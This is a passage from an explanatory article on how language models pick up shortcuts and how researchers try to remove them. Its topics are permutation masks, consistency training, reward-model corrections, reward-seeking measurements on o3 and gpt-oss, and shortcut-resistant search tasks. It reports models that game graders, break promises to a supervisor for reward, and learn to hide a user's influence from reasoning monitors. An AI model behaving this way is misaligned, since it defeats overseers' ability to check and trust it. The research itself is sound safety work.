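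Shared position numbers alone would not preserve which words belong to the same option. For example, the options "cats purr" and "dogs bark", with the words in each numbered 1 and 2, contain the same words at the same positions as the mismatched options "dogs purr" and "cats bark". If every token could attend to every other, the network could not distinguish the two pairs of options. A mask that blocks attention between options keeps each subject with its verb.

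*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar change to models that process images and text. It treats each answer line as a unit, gives all units the same position numbers and blocks attention between them. Within a unit, tokens still draw only on earlier tokens, as in the original model. The paper's analysis suggests that sharing position numbers and blocking attention between units should together remove the order bias in exact arithmetic. Computers round their results, however, so adding the same numbers in a different order can still change the last digits.

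This symmetry stops the model from using the order of the units, but each unit's text still includes its list marker, such as "A.". If someone shuffles the answers but leaves the letters in alphabetical order, "A. Paris" may become "C. Paris". A model that favours the letter A can then change its answer even though its architecture ignores order. A developer would have to test letters and positions separately to rule out that the shortcut has moved from position to letter.

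The change also prevents the tokens of one option from using information in the others, which is a problem for an option such as "both of the above." The model can compare the options only at later tokens, which still have access to all of them. A model's pretraining also didn't include several passages with the same position numbers, so it may need further training to use them well.

Building in an invariance doesn't necessarily require more computation. With a causal mask, attention over ten documents of 1,000 tokens each covers about 50 million pairs of tokens. Blocking attention between documents reduces this to about 5 million, although the model may need specialised code to run faster as a result.

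The larger difficulty is that somebody has to mark which parts of a prompt form an unordered set. This is easy on a multiple-choice test, but for the reviews and emails it requires understanding the request, which is the model's task.

A model could in principle ignore the order of its input items by sorting them into a standard order before using them. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* examines a simpler task, in which the model receives a shuffled sequence and a description of the shuffle and has to restore the original order. Undoing any shuffle means moving at least one item from a later position to an earlier one, which a causal mask prevents. A model could avoid this by writing out the sorted list after reading the prompt, since its new tokens can draw on everything before them. But then the invariance would depend on the model sorting correctly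 every time.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

A user's opinion can appear anywhere in a prompt, in any wording, so developers can't easily mask it. Consistency training instead teaches a model to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in irrelevant details. Its targets include sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to make the model comply.

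*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes two versions of the method. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the developer gives the original model a clean prompt and records its response y. The developer then trains the model to produce y for each altered prompt x, using the loss

loss = −Σ log P(y given x)

Suppose a model answers B to a question but gives B a probability of only 0.3 when the user adds "I think it's C". The loss for the second prompt is −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.2. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1.

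Activation consistency training (ACT) applies the same idea inside the network, training the model so that its internal values on the altered prompt match those on the clean one. Like the symmetry penalty for image models, both methods discourage a dependence without ruling it out. They also need the developer to supply pairs of prompts that should get the same response.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared BCT and ACT. Both reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, but BCT defended better against jailbreaks. ACT had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. The researchers had expected training on internal values to work better than it did. They also note that in consistency training the model generates its own target responses, so developers don't have to write them or reuse responses from an older model.

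However, the training target is the model's own answer to the clean prompt, so training makes the answer independent of the user's opinion but doesn't correct it. A model that wrongly answers B learns to keep answering B even when the user correctly suggests C.

To test for relocation, a developer has to check biases that were not part of the training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) includes such a check in a comparison of four methods on five models. It measures the effect of a bias as

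P(suggested answer, biased prompt) − P(suggested answer, clean prompt)

If a model chooses C for 20% of clean prompts and 60% of prompts that suggest C, the effect is 40 percentage points. The researchers divide the effect after training by the effect before it. For a bias left out of training, a ratio below 1 means the improvement spread to that bias, and a ratio above 1 means the model relies on it more than before.

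For instance, training against stated opinions might cut their effect from 40 points to 10 while the effect of a false answer key rose from 20 points to 26. The answer key's ratio of 1.3 would be evidence of relocation. An average over several held-out biases could hide this rise if the effects of the others fell. The test also has to cover both biased and clean prompts, because the difference between them could shrink if the model got worse at answering clean questions. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* guards against this by also measuring accuracy on clean questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

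The same comparison includes a separate set of 999 sycophancy questions, unlike those in training, on which a score of 50% means no sycophancy. The five models averaged 90% before consistency training, so they had plenty of room to improve.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a 2026 finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen misalignment already present in a model. This could happen if the model behaves badly on the reference prompt and training then spreads the behaviour to the other prompts, which would not count as relocation.

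The paper's title refers to another danger, obfuscation. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a developer trains such a model to reproduce the reasoning it gave for the clean prompt, the model may learn to stop mentioning the user's opinion while still being swayed by it. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would think the training had worked. Comparing the final answers with and without the opinion, as the bias measure does, would still reveal the influence.

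A model can also be too consistent. A fictional frame may be irrelevant to a request for instructions to make a weapon, but it is essential to a request for a detective story. The model has to learn when it can ignore the frame, just as an image classifier has to learn how far a 6 can be rotated before it becomes a 9.

### Correcting the reward

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns to score answers, usually from human comparisons. People tend to prefer longer answers, partly because thorough answers are longer, so a reward model can learn to use length as a shortcut for quality. The language model then learns to pad its answers.

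A common type of correction estimates how much the score rises with length and subtracts that amount. Suppose a reward model computes

score = quality + 0.5 · length + 0.3 · formatting

with length and formatting measured on comparable scales. If the three cues are unrelated, subtracting 0.5 · length leaves quality + 0.3 · formatting. The reward model relies on formatting exactly as much as before. But the language model being trained on its scores now gains nothing from extra words, while extra headings and bullet points still pay. If improving quality is difficult, training may push the language model towards formatting. The relocation would then occur in the language model, where a developer who examined only the reward model would miss it.

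The correction is harder when length and quality are related. Suppose quality rises by 0.6 on average for each unit of length, and formatting is unrelated to either. Scores then rise by 1.1 per unit of length, 0.5 from the bias and 0.6 from quality. Subtracting 1.1 · length from the scores replaces a bias of 0.5 towards long answers with a bias of 0.6 towards short ones. To avoid this, the developer needs to compare answers that differ in length but not in quality, which requires an independent measure of quality.

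Even a reward that ignores style completely may not stop a style from spreading. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that correlate with the quality of an answer but do not enter the reward. It tracks them with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. If training only makes some answers more common and others less so, the equation is

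change in average trait = covariance(w, s) / average of w

Here s is the level of the trait in an answer, and w is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's frequency, before rescaling the frequencies to add up to 1.

Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and 60% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones open with a compliment to the user, so 50% of all answers do. The grader judges only quality, and one round of training gives good answers a w of 2 and bad answers a w of 1. The covariance is 0.05 and the average w is 1.5, so compliments become 3.3 percentage points more common. If training eventually eliminated the bad answers, 60% of answers would open with a compliment.

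In one artificial experiment, each possible action had a hidden quality that determined its reward. The researchers kept the reward function the same and varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with quality. Traits became more common if they correlated positively with the reward and rarer if they correlated negatively.

This experiment used planted correlations, so its results don't show how much flattery or formatting spreads this way in commercial models. But they do affect how to interpret a correction for length. If compliments become more common after the correction, it may have shifted reliance from length to compliments, or compliments may have been spreading along with good answers anyway. To distinguish these explanations, a developer would need a second training run without the correction.

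### The grader is present in every environment

On the inferred-invariance view, developers should vary the training tasks until no shortcut works in all of them. A model that learned to exploit the file names in one programming task would fail in the others. However, reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, so every task needs a grader to score the attempts. A rule such as "do whatever the grader rewards" therefore works in all of them, whether the grader is a set of unit tests, a reward model or a person.

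This rule would satisfy IRM's constraint, because no predictor retrained for one training task could earn more reward. It resembles a shortcut that is constant across environments, but it is harder to remove. A developer can make a hospital token uninformative by collecting scans from hospitals with different disease rates, but can't add a training task in which satisfying the grader earns a low reward, because the grader's score is the reward. If the grader is accurate, doing what the developer intended also earns full reward in every task, so the developer can't use rewards to tell the two rules apart.

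Researchers call a model that follows the grader in this way a reward-seeker. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward through actions its designers did not intend. In a well-known case, a program that was supposed to race a boat drove it in circles to collect points. The program was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a grader. A coding model might be reward-seeking without reward hacking if it considers rigging its unit tests but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. Such a model behaves as intended only while it expects that cheating would be caught.

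In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs about their graders and observed whether the models' behaviour changed. This is the same kind of test as altering one cue in an image, but the cue here is the model's belief about what earns reward.

To create these beliefs, the researchers had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One collection described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. Another collection reversed the two preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, using about 20 million tokens per copy, and gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents described only what graders and users prefer and did not mention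 how an AI model behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate.

The result is a difference in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − logit(the rate when the preferences are reversed)

Here logit is another name for log-odds. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the users.

The documents had to describe two opposed preferences because a model that learns of only one party's preference can assume that others share it. One test model had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After further training on documents in which European law required comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. If the documents described only the grader's preference, a model trained to help users could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

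The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 identified the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style.

They checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

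They then applied it to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete its work only by breaking that promise. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which it broke the promise, and the gap calculated from those percentages.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
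|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Training the late version on documents saying that the grader rewards completion barely changed how often it broke its promise, while documents saying that the grader rewards honesty changed the rate substantially. In the early version, both collections reduced promise-breaking well below its starting rate. The researchers suspect this was because all the documents discuss honesty and so make it more salient.

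The trend was similar for coding style. Across 14 sets of tasks, the model on average became more inclined to follow the grader over another authority during training, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as users and European law, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so more training did not just make the model more responsive to fictional documents in general.

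In a separate test, training gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the programming tasks they tested, and note that an unnoticed difference between the documents might favour one authority. The o3 versions also differ from the finished product, which had safety training. But newer models show signs of attending to graders. The researchers cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward during training.

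vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does show that reinforcement learning need not produce a measurable reward-seeker.

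### Does more variety make reward-seeking more likely?

The o3 experiment measured a change over one training run. The later versions had also trained for longer, so the experiment can't show whether variety caused the change. *Physics of RL* uses a deliberately simple mathematical model to predict that variety favours reward-seeking.

Let p be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about its reward, a the average reward for those attempts and b the average reward for the rest. The expected reward is

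p · a + (1 − p) · b

If a is greater than b, training increases p. The model also improves at each task by ordinary means, which raises b and weakens the pressure towards reward-seeking. With few tasks, b can catch up before p has grown much.

More task variety changes this race if the habit of reasoning about reward transfers between tasks but ordinary skills don't. Every task then helps increase p, while each ordinary skill improves only through its own task. A model that rarely reasons about reward has few chances to learn that doing so increases reward, so it needs more tasks before the habit becomes dominant. In the simplest case, a habit that is ten times rarer at the start needs about ten times as many tasks. *Physics of RL* plots the starting probability against the necessary variety on logarithmic scales and finds a roughly straight line.

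Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can measure each one. The team tested the framework on several training pipelines, and they argue that such measurements provide common ground for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

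The prediction from *Physics of RL* would be a serious problem for the inferred-invariance view, but it depends on what transfers between tasks. Arithmetic, careful reading and trying to do what the user asked also help in many tasks. If these improve as quickly as reasoning about the grader, training on a variety of tasks will not particularly favour reward-seeking. A model can also earn high reward without any concept of a grader. Researchers could test the prediction directly by training copies of one model for the same length of time on different numbers of tasks, then applying the contrastive test to each copy.

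Even if varied training tasks don't cause reward-seeking, adding more of them may not remove it. Højmark and colleagues argue that this can't work reliably, because a competent reward-seeker earns as much reward as a model with the intended goal, and can earn more when the grader makes mistakes. Training against a particular bad behaviour might also teach a reward-seeker only that graders penalise that behaviour in that setting, without changing its broader strategy.

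### Removing shortcuts from the tasks

A developer can also leave the model alone and design tasks in which the shortcuts don't work. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for search agents, which answer difficult questions by searching the web many times and combining what they find.

Developers often make training questions harder by adding clues. But an agent needs only enough clues to single out the answer, so the difficulty depends on the cheapest sufficient set:

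minimum cost = the smallest number of searches that verifies any set of clues sufficient to identify the answer

If a question has eight clues and one of them is a distinctive quotation, a single search may be enough. The other seven add length without requiring any more work. Deng and colleagues identify four shortcuts of this sort and design their questions to avoid them:

| Shortcut | Countermeasure |
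|---|---|
| One clue fits only the answer or a few candidates | Choose clues that are vague alone but identify the answer together |
| One web page confirms several clues | Take facts from different sources, or combine separate records into a new fact |
| The question contains names or dates that the agent can search for directly | Withhold names and replace a date such as 1863 with "the second half of the nineteenth century" |
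| The model already knows the answer | Ask about obscure subjects, preferably without an English Wikipedia page |

A strong search agent then attempts each question. If it succeeds too easily, the system revises the question and tries again. This fixed 70% of the questions that were prone to shortcuts and raised the average number of searches from 28.7 to 55.6. But the share of successful attempts in which the agent named the answer before finding it fell only from 15.7% to 12.4%. The revisions evidently did more to make the agent search than to stop it from guessing from memory.

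To find out whether the resulting questions are better for training, the researchers used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to produce four sets of 3,000 demonstrations. Three sets used questions from existing collections, and one used the new questions. They trained the same smaller model on each set and tested it on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches.

| Questions in the training set | Average searches | Round in which the answer first appeared | Answer named before evidence | BrowseComp score |
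|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing, short searches | 30 | 4.3 | 8.7% | 55.7 |
| Existing, medium searches | 65 | 7.6 | 13.4% | 59.7 |
| Existing, long searches | 100 | 10.7 | 16.1% | 60.7 |
| FORT | 100 | 18.9 | 9.2% | 63.9 |

Existing questions that involved longer searches were also answered from memory more often. Selecting questions only for the amount of searching therefore favoured one kind of difficulty but let in more of this shortcut. The new questions required just as many searches but were answered from memory less often, and training on them raised the score by 3.2 points.

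Removing the countermeasures one after another raised the share of questions DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved from 64.2% to 92.0% and cut its searches to a third. The model named the answer before finding it in 26.1% of successful attempts, up from 12.7%. But models trained on data from the full method scored 61.9 on BrowseComp, compared with 58.1 and 54.9 for two versions with fewer countermeasures. Choosing training questions by how many the agent could solve would therefore have favored the worst set.

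The finished 35-billion-parameter agent scored 83.3, while the model it started from scored 62.9. Most of that improvement can't be credited to the absence of shortcuts, since the agent also learned from a much stronger model and had help managing long searches. The 3.2-point gain comes from a more closely matched comparison, although the questions in the two sets may also differ in subject and style.

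This approach avoids the need to specify an invariance for the whole of language. However, someone still has to anticipate the shortcuts, and making questions vaguer can make them ambiguous. In a manual check of questions that the search agent had initially failed to solve, only 72% had a unique answer. Revision raised this to 90%.

The trained model did better on benchmark questions from a different source, which is consistent with the shortcut being prevented rather than moved elsewhere. But the measurements of answers from memory cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro's demonstrations, not the trained agents, which might still rely on what they remember. Researchers could test this by altering the retrieved pages to contradict a well-known fact and seeing which answer the agents give.
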